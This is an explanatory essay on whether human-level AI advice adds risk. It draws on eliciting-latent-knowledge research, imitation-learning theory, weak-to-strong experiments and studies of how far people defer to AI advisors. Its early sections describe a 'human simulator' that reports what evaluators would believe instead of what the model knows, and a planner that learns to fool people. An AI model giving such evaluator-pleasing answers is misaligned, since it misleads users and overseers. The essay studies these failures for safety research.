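# Is an AI advisor that is only as accurate as human advisors an added risk?

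## What is a model that gives only human-level advice?

Many people now consult an AI model before making a decision, as they would a doctor, a lawyer or a knowledgeable friend. Developers train these models partly on human judgments. People mark the candidate answers they think are right, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. On many questions, the training procedure has no way to check whether an answer is right except through these people's judgments. A model may therefore learn to give the answer people would approve of, even when that answer is wrong and information inside the model points to the right one.

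A model that gives only human-level advice gives advice about as good as a human advisor's and no better. One view is that people lose only the benefit they would have had from a model that reported what it knows. Another is that the model also creates an added risk, meaning harm beyond what would have occurred if people had kept their human advisors or decided alone. To choose between these views, we need to be clear about what kind of model this is and what "as good as a human" means.

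### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example, an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it even though the camera still shows a diamond. In Astral Codex Ten's plain-language retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the photograph's presence, and in that sense it "knows" about the theft.

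The developers want access to this knowledge, so they add a reporter, a second output that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases that humans can judge with confidence, for example runs in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. Humans watch these runs and answer the questions, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers hope it will still answer correctly in cases that no human can follow.

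Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. If those variables track what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator doesn't use those variables. It works out what a person would conclude from the video and the action sequence. On the training cases the humans are right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same loss (the score that training drives down). Their answers can differ when the camera misleads. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. The human simulator says the diamond is on the pedestal in both, while the direct translator says so only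 in the world where it is safe.

The direct translator and the human simulator tie only as long as the humans make no mistakes. Suppose one theft in the training data fools them and they record the diamond as safe. Training then penalizes the direct translator for giving the true answer, but not the human simulator, which repeats the mistake. As Astral Codex Ten explains, after a single wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits every example, while "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

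How bad this is depends on how many errors the training can tolerate. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable, provided that the learning procedure already favors the honest reporter. They think trainers could reach very low error rates by scoring only the cases humans are sure of and by using a critic model to point out possible mistakes. They regard the tie itself as a more fundamental obstacle than these errors. Such low rates seem achievable when the question is whether a diamond is on a pedestal, but expecting them looks optimistic for medical or legal questions, where qualified people get a noticeable share of cases wrong with full confidence.

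Better labels are only a partial fix. Christiano and colleagues consider having a skilled human operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool an onlooker, and then label the results knowing what they did. This penalizes a reporter that simulates the onlooker, but not one that simulates a more thorough human who checks every trick the operator could have thought of. So the level of a human simulator depends on who did the labeling, and could range from that of a hurried rater to that of a very well-informed expert.

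In the original example, a planner also searches for actions whose results look good to people. If the planner relies on a human simulator, training rewards it for fooling people. That hazard is serious, but it is different from the risk of advice, where a person asks a question, gets an answer and then decides. The rest of this discussion covers only advice.

### What can be proved about the problem

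Friedl, Ward and colleagues turn the vault argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They describe training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the model's answer and its reward, and whose arrows show what depends on what. They call an answer honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. An evaluation simulator gives the value that the evaluator considers most probable, so it is a human simulator whenever the evaluator is human. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 if it doesn't.

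One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the model's best prediction of the evaluator's answer differs from its best prediction of the correct answer. In those cases, any model that gets the maximum reward must give the evaluator's answer, because only matching that answer is rewarded. Occasional random mistakes don't have this effect, because the correct answer is still the best prediction of what the evaluator will say.

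The other theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it. Matching the truth and matching the evaluator then require the same answers throughout training but different answers in that situation. A training method that does not distinguish between models that do equally well in training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's accurate labels. Those labels don't determine what the model will answer about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

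The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Their models are optimal across a range of circumstances, which no real model is. The model and evaluator share the same variables, so each question means the same thing to both, and the model is never mistaken about what it observes. The theorem on learnable mistakes also requires that the best policy change with circumstances and that the model's answer not influence the other facts the reward depends on.

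The result for perfect evaluators also shows only that the bad outcome may happen, without giving its probability. It doesn't rule out methods that inspect a model's internals or that happen to favor direct translation. The title's claim of impossibility applies to a guarantee, so these theorems don't show that any particular model on the market is a human simulator.

A single model could plausibly report what it knows on some subjects and simulate people on others. Where trainers can check an answer against the fact itself, such as the temperature a thermometer shows, they can reward true answers directly, and a model that copies human mistakes earns less reward.

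### Three meanings of "as accurate as a human advisor"

Human-level advice is right as often as the advice of the human advisors it is compared with. This definition sets how many errors the model makes, but not which cases it gets wrong. The model could give the same answer as the human on every case. It could also err on the same kinds of case without matching the human on each one, or err on different kinds of case. The table shows an invented example of ten scans, each with or without a fracture. Five of the scans are clear and five are faint.

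| Scan | Human advisor | Model with the same answers | Model with the same kinds of error | Model with different errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (clear) | right | right | right | wrong |
| 2 (clear) | right | right | right | wrong |
| 3 (clear) | right | right | right | wrong |
| 4 (clear) | right | right | right | right |
| 5 (clear) | right | right | right | right |
| 6 (faint) | wrong | wrong | right | right |
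| 7 (faint) | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 8 (faint) | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 9 (faint) | right | right | wrong | right |
| 10 (faint) | right | right | right | right |
| Number right | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Errors shared with the human | – | 3 | 2 | 0 |

All four advisors are right seven times out of ten. If a clinic replaced the human with the model that gives the same answers, and everybody used its advice exactly as before, every patient would get the same result. With the model that makes different errors, the clinic would see the same number of mistakes, but on different patients. Shared errors also matter when one advisor is used to check another, because two advisors who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question give the same answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

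Researchers measure this overlap with a number called error consistency. As *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) sets out, it applies Cohen's κ, a standard correction for chance agreement, to the question of whether two classifiers are right and wrong on the same items:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which both advisors are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two advisors who are each right 70% of the time, p_e is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The model with the same answers has p_o = 1 and κ = 1. The model with the same kinds of error has p_o = 0.8 and κ of about 0.52, and the model with different errors has p_o = 0.4 and κ of about −0.43. When accuracies are equal, a positive κ means the two advisors agree as often as if one had copied the other's success or failure on that share of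 cases and answered independently on the rest. If κ is above zero, their errors are correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. An independent check is a second judgment whose errors don't tend to coincide with the first's in this way.

On image tasks, real models fall between the extremes. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and human observers. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how models group visual elements, the strongest frontier models reached 0.54 to 0.59, higher than the average pair of humans. The same study shows that accuracy and error pattern are only loosely related. The image model SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its successes correlated only 0.53 with how easy people found each item, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Image tasks are very different from advice on a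 contract or a diagnosis, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to such advice, but they do show that some recent models make mistakes in much the same places as people.

A human simulator gives the same answers as the typical evaluator. It makes the same kinds of error as any one human advisor, but not necessarily the same errors, because an individual advisor also has bad days.

### Slips and shared errors

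Because people have those bad days, a human simulator is somewhat better than most of the people it imitates. Some human errors are slips, such as a tired reader missing a line or misreading a number, and different readers make different ones. Other errors are shared, because the evidence misleads nearly everyone in the same way, as the taped photograph does. A model that predicts the usual answer avoids the slips but repeats the shared errors. Friedl and colleagues likewise distinguish random mistakes, which can leave honesty the best policy, from learnable ones.

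Psychologists found long before language models that a formula imitating a person's judgments can be slightly more accurate than the person. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the typical formula's predictions correlated 0.31. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, and a formula that imitated this average did no better (0.33), since averaging had already removed most of the random errors.

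A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46 from the same 11 scores. Most of the gap between 0.35 and 0.46 is shared error, meaning that the psychologists as a group gave the scores the wrong weights. Averaging also cancels lasting personal quirks, so only part of the rise from 0.28 to 0.35 comes from removing slips. A perfect simulator of the group's typical judgment would have been more accurate than most of the psychologists but less accurate than the best one, who reached 0.39.

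Language models show the same effect, sometimes much more strongly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in its data. This depends on low-temperature sampling, which means picking the most probable move nearly every time instead of drawing moves in proportion to their probability. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a set of fictional facts and 100 artificial experts, each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. A small model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Because the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, the right answer is usually the most common one even though most experts get it wrong. But Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often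 share misconceptions, and then the most common answer can be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that each advisor is wrong on 30 cases in 100. On 10 of them the evidence misleads everybody, and the other 20 are slips that fall on different cases for different advisors. A model that simulates the typical advisor would then be wrong on about 10 cases, a third as many as any individual. Its accuracy would be merely human-level only if the human advisors seldom slip, as with an unhurried specialist or a panel, or if nearly all errors in the field are shared. Anyone who says that a model is no more accurate than human advisors should therefore say which advisors they mean. Most other people would also make the errors that remain.

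### Words for how people use advice

The outcome for a person depends on how they use the advice as well as on the advisor's accuracy. A few terms recur in research on how people use advice.

Deference means replacing one's own answer with an advisor's. Experimenters usually measure it by asking people a question, giving them advice and asking again. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, for example, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) record whether the person switched to the advisor's answer and how far the person's confidence moved toward it. Deference shows in disagreement cases, where the person's first answer differs from the advisor's.

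Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead a doctor to treat a fracture that the software reported but the patient doesn't have, which is an error of commission. It can also lead the doctor to miss a real fracture because the software didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both kinds of error when decision aids are imperfect.

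Abstention means declining to answer or decide because one doesn't know enough. A human advisor who says "ask a specialist" is abstaining, and a human simulator would do the same wherever its evaluators would have. It's easy to miss abstention in accuracy figures, because two advisors may be equally accurate on the cases they both answer while one also answers the cases the other would have declined.

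## Why might such a model be no more than a missed benefit?

In the clinic example, swapping the human advisor for a model with the same answers changed nothing for patients. The view that human-level advice costs people only a forgone benefit applies this reasoning to advice in general. At its strongest, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model gives the advice that a human advisor would have given.
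2. People would have acted on that advice anyway, and just as readily, if a human had given it.
3. Nothing else about their decisions changes. They face the same decisions and make the same checks before acting.
4. So the only thing people lose is the better advice that the model could have given and didn't.

Suppose a tenant asks a model whether the landlord may keep a deposit. The model wrongly says yes, as would a friend who knows some law, and the tenant drops the claim in either case. The model had the information to answer correctly, so the tenant missed a benefit, but the tenant would have lost the money without the model too.

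Each premise has some support. A human simulator gives a human's advice almost by definition, and when it differs from an individual advisor, it is often because it avoids a slip, which helps. People who know that two advisors are right equally often, and on the same kinds of case, have no reason to act more readily on one's advice than the other's. Illnesses and rent disputes mostly arise regardless of who is available to give advice. A hospital that requires two readings of every scan and replaces one reader with a model comes close to meeting all three premises.

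### Who holds this view

In AI safety research, the idea comes up mainly in discussions of imitation learning, or training a model to copy what people do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency, and concludes that imitators probably can't compete with other kinds of AI in the longer term. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) expects an imitator to act mostly as its human mentor would. The paper proposes a cautious agent instead, and the main hoped-for advantage is that this agent might outperform the mentor. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), imitation has many of the same safety benefits as the paper's own approach of having models predict what people would write, but the "basic problem" is that nothing suggests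 an imitator would go beyond the abilities of the people it copies.

In all three works, the imitator's main fault is that it isn't good enough. That comes close to assuming the forgone-benefit view, though the works are about AI systems in general, not how people use advice. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a LessWrong post on the vault problem, finds a similar fault in the human simulator. A reporter that learns from human-level questions to do its own reasoning, without looking at the predictor, will fail on harder questions. Christiano and colleagues were worried instead about a planner that learns to fool people, so they shouldn't be counted as holding this view.

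In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a stronger claim about a narrower danger, human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from one. I see no comparable protection against ordinary bad advice in this argument.

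 People give bad advice all the time, so a model that gives it too is imitating them well.

None of these works sets out all four steps for advice, so the numbered argument is a reconstruction.

### A theorem about safe imitation

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) comes closest to a proof. It describes an imitator that gradually takes over from a demonstrator, the person whose choices it learns to copy. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well that model has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. At each step, the imitator gives every possible action the lowest probability that any of the top-weighted models assigns to it. When those models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability.

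Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, a similar event is also unlikely with the imitator. The guarantee is loose, because as the event's probability under the demonstrator shrinks toward zero, the limit on its probability under the imitator may shrink far more slowly. The proof also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings.

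In a simulation of the method, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits once it is clear that the recommendations no longer match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator turned to the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of the requests alone.

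The guarantee holds only in what Cohen and colleagues call a fair setting, where the effect of an action doesn't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The simulated clients meet this condition because they react only to the restaurants and ask equally often whoever is choosing. With advice, the setting includes the person who receives it. If that person follows the same sentence more readily because a machine produced it, asks more questions because the machine is always available, or skips a second opinion, the setting isn't fair and the guarantee doesn't apply. Fairness is a mathematical version of the assumption that people respond to the advice as before and change nothing else.

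### How experiments score a missed gain

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure that fits the forgone-benefit view well. Working at OpenAI, they wanted to know what happens when people train a model that knows more than they do. As a stand-in, they used a weak AI model to train a stronger one and compared three levels of performance. The supervisor is usually a small model trained on correct answers. The student is a larger model trained on the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. The ceiling is what the larger model achieves when trained on correct answers, which roughly represents everything it knows about the task. The measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

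PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that does as well as the ceiling scores 1, and one that does no better than its supervisor scores 0.

In one of their experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student, a classifier built on a newer vision model, reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. Its PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. The remaining 10.7 percentage points are a forgone benefit. If the student had only matched AlexNet's 56.6%, its PGR would have been 0 and the forgone benefit would have been the full 18.3 points.

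A perfect imitator gets a PGR of exactly zero, as the research group EleutherAI points out in its own experiments with open models. Burns and colleagues came close to building one by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could copy it. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. Without the added answers, students usually performed better than the supervisor but below the ceiling. The largest students often scored above 0.5 on standard language tasks, but students usually scored only about 0.1 on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. That last task is the closest of the three they studied to the way developers train assistants on human judgments.

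These scores may overstate how well future models will perform. Burns and colleagues expect such models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas the students in their experiments had no special practice at imitating small models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the same formula. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds theoretical reasons for concern: a weak supervisor limits what the student can achieve, and too much training on the supervisor's answers makes the student copy its errors.

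A PGR of 0 means that the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor, since a less accurate student would get a negative score. The metric therefore counts such a model as a missed gain and not as a harm. But this isn't evidence that the model does no added harm, because the test contains only questions and answers. Nobody in it decides whether to follow an answer, asks an extra question or cancels a second opinion, so the score would be 0 whether or not the model changed any of these things. The score also doesn't depend on which cases the model gets wrong. With the human advisor as supervisor, all three models in the fracture example would score 0, although one of them is wrong about entirely different patients than the advisor.

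### Three comparisons

To measure how much worse off a model leaves people, we have to compare the decisions they make with it to the decisions they would make otherwise. There are three natural comparisons. Let M be how well people's decisions turn out when they use the human-level model.

| What people would have instead | How well their decisions would turn out | Difference from the human-level model |
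| --- | --- | --- |
| A model that reports what it knows | K | K − M is the forgone benefit |
| Their human advisors | H | H − M, if positive, is an added risk |
| No advice | A | A − M, if positive, is an added risk |

The forgone benefit can be large whether the human-level model is better or worse than people's human advisors, and whether it is better or worse than having no advisor. Suppose people would get 90 decisions in 100 right with a model that reported what it knows, 70 with their human advisors, 65 with the human-level model and 60 alone. The forgone benefit is then 25 decisions. People who gave up a human advisor for the model also face an added risk of 5 decisions, while people who had nobody to ask get 5 more right. The 5 lost decisions are already part of the 25, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

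Someone who calls human-level advice a wasted opportunity and someone who calls it dangerous may therefore both be right about the same model. They disagree only if the first person also claims that people lose nothing else. That claim is about H − M and A − M, so measuring K − M cannot settle it.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer considering whether to invest in more honest models needs to know what benefit would be missed without them. A hospital thinking of replacing its advisors mostly needs to know how the model compares with those advisors, and someone who can't afford a lawyer may need to know how it compares with no advice.

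### Where the argument can fail

The argument is weak where it assumes that people would have acted on the advice anyway and that nothing else about their decisions changes. These assumptions can be false even if the model's answers match the human advisor's word for word.

Such a model could add risk if people defer to it more than to a human advisor. Astral Codex Ten imagines a person who believes a model is completely honest and asks it for a superintelligent insight. The model predicts what this person already believes and replies that their outgroup causes all problems. The person is delighted, but they have missed out on a real insight and may now hold their old prejudice with more confidence than if a neighbor had voiced it.

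The argument that people would defer to a model as much as to a human depends on their knowing how accurate their advisors are. A model's accuracy is hard to judge because its honesty may vary from subject to subject. Someone who has seen it get difficult calculations right could reasonably, but wrongly, expect equally good advice about a lawsuit. People could also underestimate the model's accuracy. Those who distrust machines would follow it less than they would follow a human, avoiding some of its mistakes but missing some of its good advice.

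People may also bring the model more decisions than they would bring a human advisor. A lawyer's fees and office hours limit how often people consult one, while a model is available at any hour for almost nothing. Some of the extra questions will concern choices that people would otherwise have made alone, put off or never considered. In those cases the model's mistakes don't replace a human advisor's, so the model could leave people worse off even if it is just as accurate. It could also help them a great deal if they would have decided badly without it.

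Finally, people may make fewer independent checks. For example, a patient who used to see a family doctor and then a specialist may now ask only a model. Even if the model is as accurate as the family doctor, mistakes that the specialist would have caught now go uncorrected. The same can happen if the patient still sees the specialist but the specialist consults the same model. A test of the model's accuracy would not detect either change.

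## Do people follow AI advice more than equally accurate human advice?

The forgone-benefit view assumes that people act equally readily on advice from a model and advice from a person. Psychologists tested versions of this assumption before today's chatbots existed and got opposite results. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm is still the better choice. They named this algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's, and named this algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true if people start out trusting a machine and lose that trust when they see it fail. Expertise may also matter. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that algorithm appreciation weakens among people who know the subject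 well.

The advisors in most of this early work gave only a number or picked one of two options. A chatbot also gives reasons and answers objections. The most useful evidence therefore comes from conversations in which a model and a person defend equally accurate answers, as in an experiment by Jones and colleagues.

### A model and a person with equally accurate answers

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 hard two-choice questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and people get about half of them right. One question is whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text chat, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers assigned the advisor an answer to argue for, whether or not it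 was correct. This was the participant's first answer on two of the five questions and the opposite answer on the other three, which always included the last.

In Experiment 4, some participants had GPT-5 as their advisor and others had another participant recruited online. The researchers used the same method to assign both kinds of advisor the answers they argued for, so those answers were equally accurate by design. In the "helpful" groups, the advisor argued for the right answer in all four opening conversations. In the "mixed" groups, the advisor did so in two of the four. In the final conversation, the assigned answer was right about half the time in every group. Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The instructions referred to both human and AI advisors only as "an advisor".

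The table shows how often the participant ended up with the advisor's answer.

| Conversations | GPT-5 | Human advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 83% | 65% |
| First conversation, advisor disagreed with the participant | 83% | 50% |
| Final conversation, advisor right in all four before it | 90% | 51% |
| Final conversation, advisor right in two of the four before it | 55% | 45% |
| Final conversation, advisor's answer true | 78% | 65% |
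| Final conversation, advisor's answer false | 63% | 33% |

The first row understates how much more participants deferred to the model, because it includes conversations in which the advisor defended what the participant already thought. When the advisor and participant disagreed, the model's lead was larger. It was 33 percentage points in the first conversation, when participants had no track record to judge by. Most of the assigned answers in that conversation were true, which helps any advisor. But in the mixed groups, where the assigned answer was true half the time, participants still sided with the model in 74% of first disagreements and with the humans in 50%. Across all the final conversations, the figures were about 71% and 48%.

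A good record helped the model far more than it helped human advisors. GPT-5 did 35 points better after four right answers than after two, while human advisors did only 6 points better. Jones and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People may expect a machine to be consistent, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to its next one. Or the human advisors may have explained their correct answers so poorly that they lost the credit for being right. In the exit survey, participants thought the helpful model and the helpful human advisors had made about the same number of errors, but a good record raised only the model's reliability rating.

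The model's lead was 39 points after a flawless record and 10 points after a record of half right and half wrong. Human-level accuracy falls between these two records, but the experiment did not include an advisor in that range, such as one who is right seven times in ten.

The last two rows of the table show that the model's lead was 13 points when it was right and 30 points when it was wrong. Chance could easily have produced this difference: a test of whether the advantage of arguing for the truth differed between the two kinds of advisor gave a p-value of 0.27. If the difference were real, it would be the most worrying result, because it would suggest that people were better at rejecting bad advice from a human. The experiment does establish that people followed the model more often. Whether that hurts them depends on how often they and their advisor are right.

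### Who the human advisors were

The human advisors were ordinary participants who knew no more about physics than the people they advised. Advisors in ordinary life mostly say what they believe, but these participants had to defend whichever side they drew. In 48% of conversations, that was the side they had rejected when they answered the question themselves.

We can roughly correct for this by counting only sincere advisors, meaning those who argued for their own first answer. In the final conversations, these human advisors won 56% of the time when their answer was true and 43% when it was false. Human advisors did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a falsehood after answering correctly themselves. The model's lead over the sincere advisors is 22 points on true answers and 20 points on false ones, so it is still well ahead, but its lead is no longer larger on false answers. These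 percentages come from splitting 123 conversations four ways, so they could easily be off by ten points or more.

Some human advisors also didn't try very hard. In about 9% of conversations they didn't argue for their assigned side, and they almost never won those conversations when the participant disagreed. When they did argue for it, they won 54% of disagreements, so low effort explains only a few percentage points of the gap.

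The quality of the explanations probably accounts for more of the difference. The model's typical message was about four times as long as the humans' (237 characters against 56), and the model used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Although the two kinds of advisor recommended equally accurate answers, the humans gave less accurate reasons. Even when defending a true answer, they made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with about 5% for the model.

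A doctor or a lawyer would explain things better than a stranger recruited online. Jones and colleagues cite other work in which language models were about as effective as expert political consultants and expert debaters at changing political opinions. This suggests that the model's lead shrinks, perhaps to nothing, when the human is a skilled persuader. Experiment 4 is therefore better evidence about people who would otherwise ask a friend than about people who would otherwise pay a professional.

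The study has other limitations. Participants were not paid for correct answers, and they may have changed their opinions more easily than they would over a medical or financial decision. The researchers measured opinions immediately after each chat, so the effect may fade. Participants who had no human partner after three minutes were given the model instead. They made up 47% of the model group, though the result held when the researchers excluded them.

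### How people learn whether to trust an advisor

Someone who can tell how good an advisor is has no reason to defer too much. The three earlier experiments tested whether people can tell, with 671 students at one American university as participants and GPT-4.5 as the advisor. The advisor was helpful, mixed or "unhelpful", and the unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer in all four opening conversations. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2, and Experiment 3 randomly assigned them to learn it or not. Experiment 3 also included a version without conversation, in which a single line of text stated the advisor's answer without giving a reason.

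The table shows how often the advisor won the final conversation, in which it always disagreed with the participant.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, conversation | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | no | 38% | – | 48% |
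| 3, one-line hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |

The percentages are lower in Experiment 3 because participants were harder to persuade on the final question. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was a question the participant had been very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Fewer than 3% would have switched by chance.

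Participants who saw the correct answers took the advisor's record into account, but only a little when they were unsure of themselves. In Experiment 1, they still followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row 61% of the time. Participants who didn't see the correct answers made no detectable adjustment. In Experiment 3, they even followed the always-wrong advisor slightly more often than the always-right one, though the difference could be due to chance.

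Trust was also high from the start. In Experiment 4, people adopted the model's answer in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the advisor more as it proved accurate, but a perfect record raised adoption only to 90%, which was not a significant change. Most changes in reliance were drops after feedback exposed mistakes. In Experiment 1, people adopted the mixed advisor's answer in 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. This fits the idea that people appreciate AI advice at first and become averse to it after seeing errors.

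In Experiment 2, participants who never saw a correct answer still said that the always-wrong advisor had made more mistakes than the always-right one, and they resisted more of its claims in the opening conversations. But they didn't carry this suspicion over to the next question. Resistance to false answers also depended on participants' confidence. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one when they were 90% confident, and about 1 point more likely when they were 50% confident. People usually ask for advice because they are unsure, so this protection is weakest when they most need it. Participants who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves expert in the subject were not.

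Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. A patient who recovers doesn't know whether the treatment helped, and a tenant who drops a claim never learns how a court would have ruled. In such cases the high initial trust would tend to persist. But Jones and colleagues didn't test human advisors without feedback, so we don't know whether people would misjudge a person just as badly. They do cite older experiments in which people learned how good an advisor was without being told the answers. In one, advisors guessed the date of a historical event and gave a range, and people could recognize a poor advisor by an absurd date or a very wide range. A fluent explanation can hide an absurd answer, which may be why conversation with a model is harder to judge.

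### Does the word "AI" make people follow?

People might defer to a model because they believe that machines are objective or know everything. If so, they should follow the same advice more when it is labelled as coming from an AI than from a human. Gaube and colleagues tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor looked at eight chest X-rays with a written diagnosis attached, made a final diagnosis and rated the advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice and deliberately made it wrong in two of each doctor's eight cases. To isolate the effect of the label, the experiment varied only whether doctors were told that the advice came from an AI system or from an experienced radiologist.

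Wrong advice made the doctors much less accurate. Radiologists were about 40% more accurate with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other doctors about 38%. Some 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors followed the wrong advice both times they received it, and made errors as a result. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much.

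This is strong evidence against a large label effect among doctors reading X-rays. But the doctors didn't make a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't show who changed their mind. It also had no group that worked without advice, and with only two wrong diagnoses per doctor, it could have missed a small difference between the labels.

Members of the public also say they trust AI less. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical answers to patients' questions. Those who believed an AI had written the answers rated them as less reliable and less empathetic than those who believed a doctor had. They were also less willing to follow the answers in the study that asked about this. When the same people could save a link to the service, 18.5% of the AI group and 19.3% of the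 doctor group did. The label made no difference to this choice, which is closer to behavior than a rating is.

A third test comes from Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. In their online game, 69 university students played city managers and forecast such things as the number of applications to a grant program. They made a first forecast, saw a recommended number and made a final forecast. The recommendation supposedly came from the city's own system ("enterprise AI"), from an outside assistant ("personal AI") or from a human expert. In fact the researchers had fixed all the numbers beforehand. For each source they estimated a weight w, using

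final forecast = (1 − w) × first forecast + w × recommendation

A player who first says 400, sees a recommendation of 500 and then answers 455 has given the recommendation a weight of 0.55. The fitted weight was 0.65 for the city's own system and 0.55 for both the outside assistant and the human expert.

Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game is best read as showing no clear difference in how much people relied on the city's AI (enterprise AI), a personal AI assistant and a human expert. The estimated weight people gave to advice was slightly higher for enterprise AI than for the expert, and the same for personal AI as for the expert. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.4 to 0.8 for enterprise AI and from about 0.4 to 0.7 for the other two. Each source also appeared on only two forecasting tasks, which differed between sources and came in the same order for everyone,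 so an easier task could have produced a higher weight. The ranking changed when Liu and Sinchaisri calculated how far each player moved toward the recommendation and averaged over players, which stops a few large revisions from dominating. On that measure, the human expert came first at 0.44, followed by personal AI at 0.41 and enterprise AI at 0.38.

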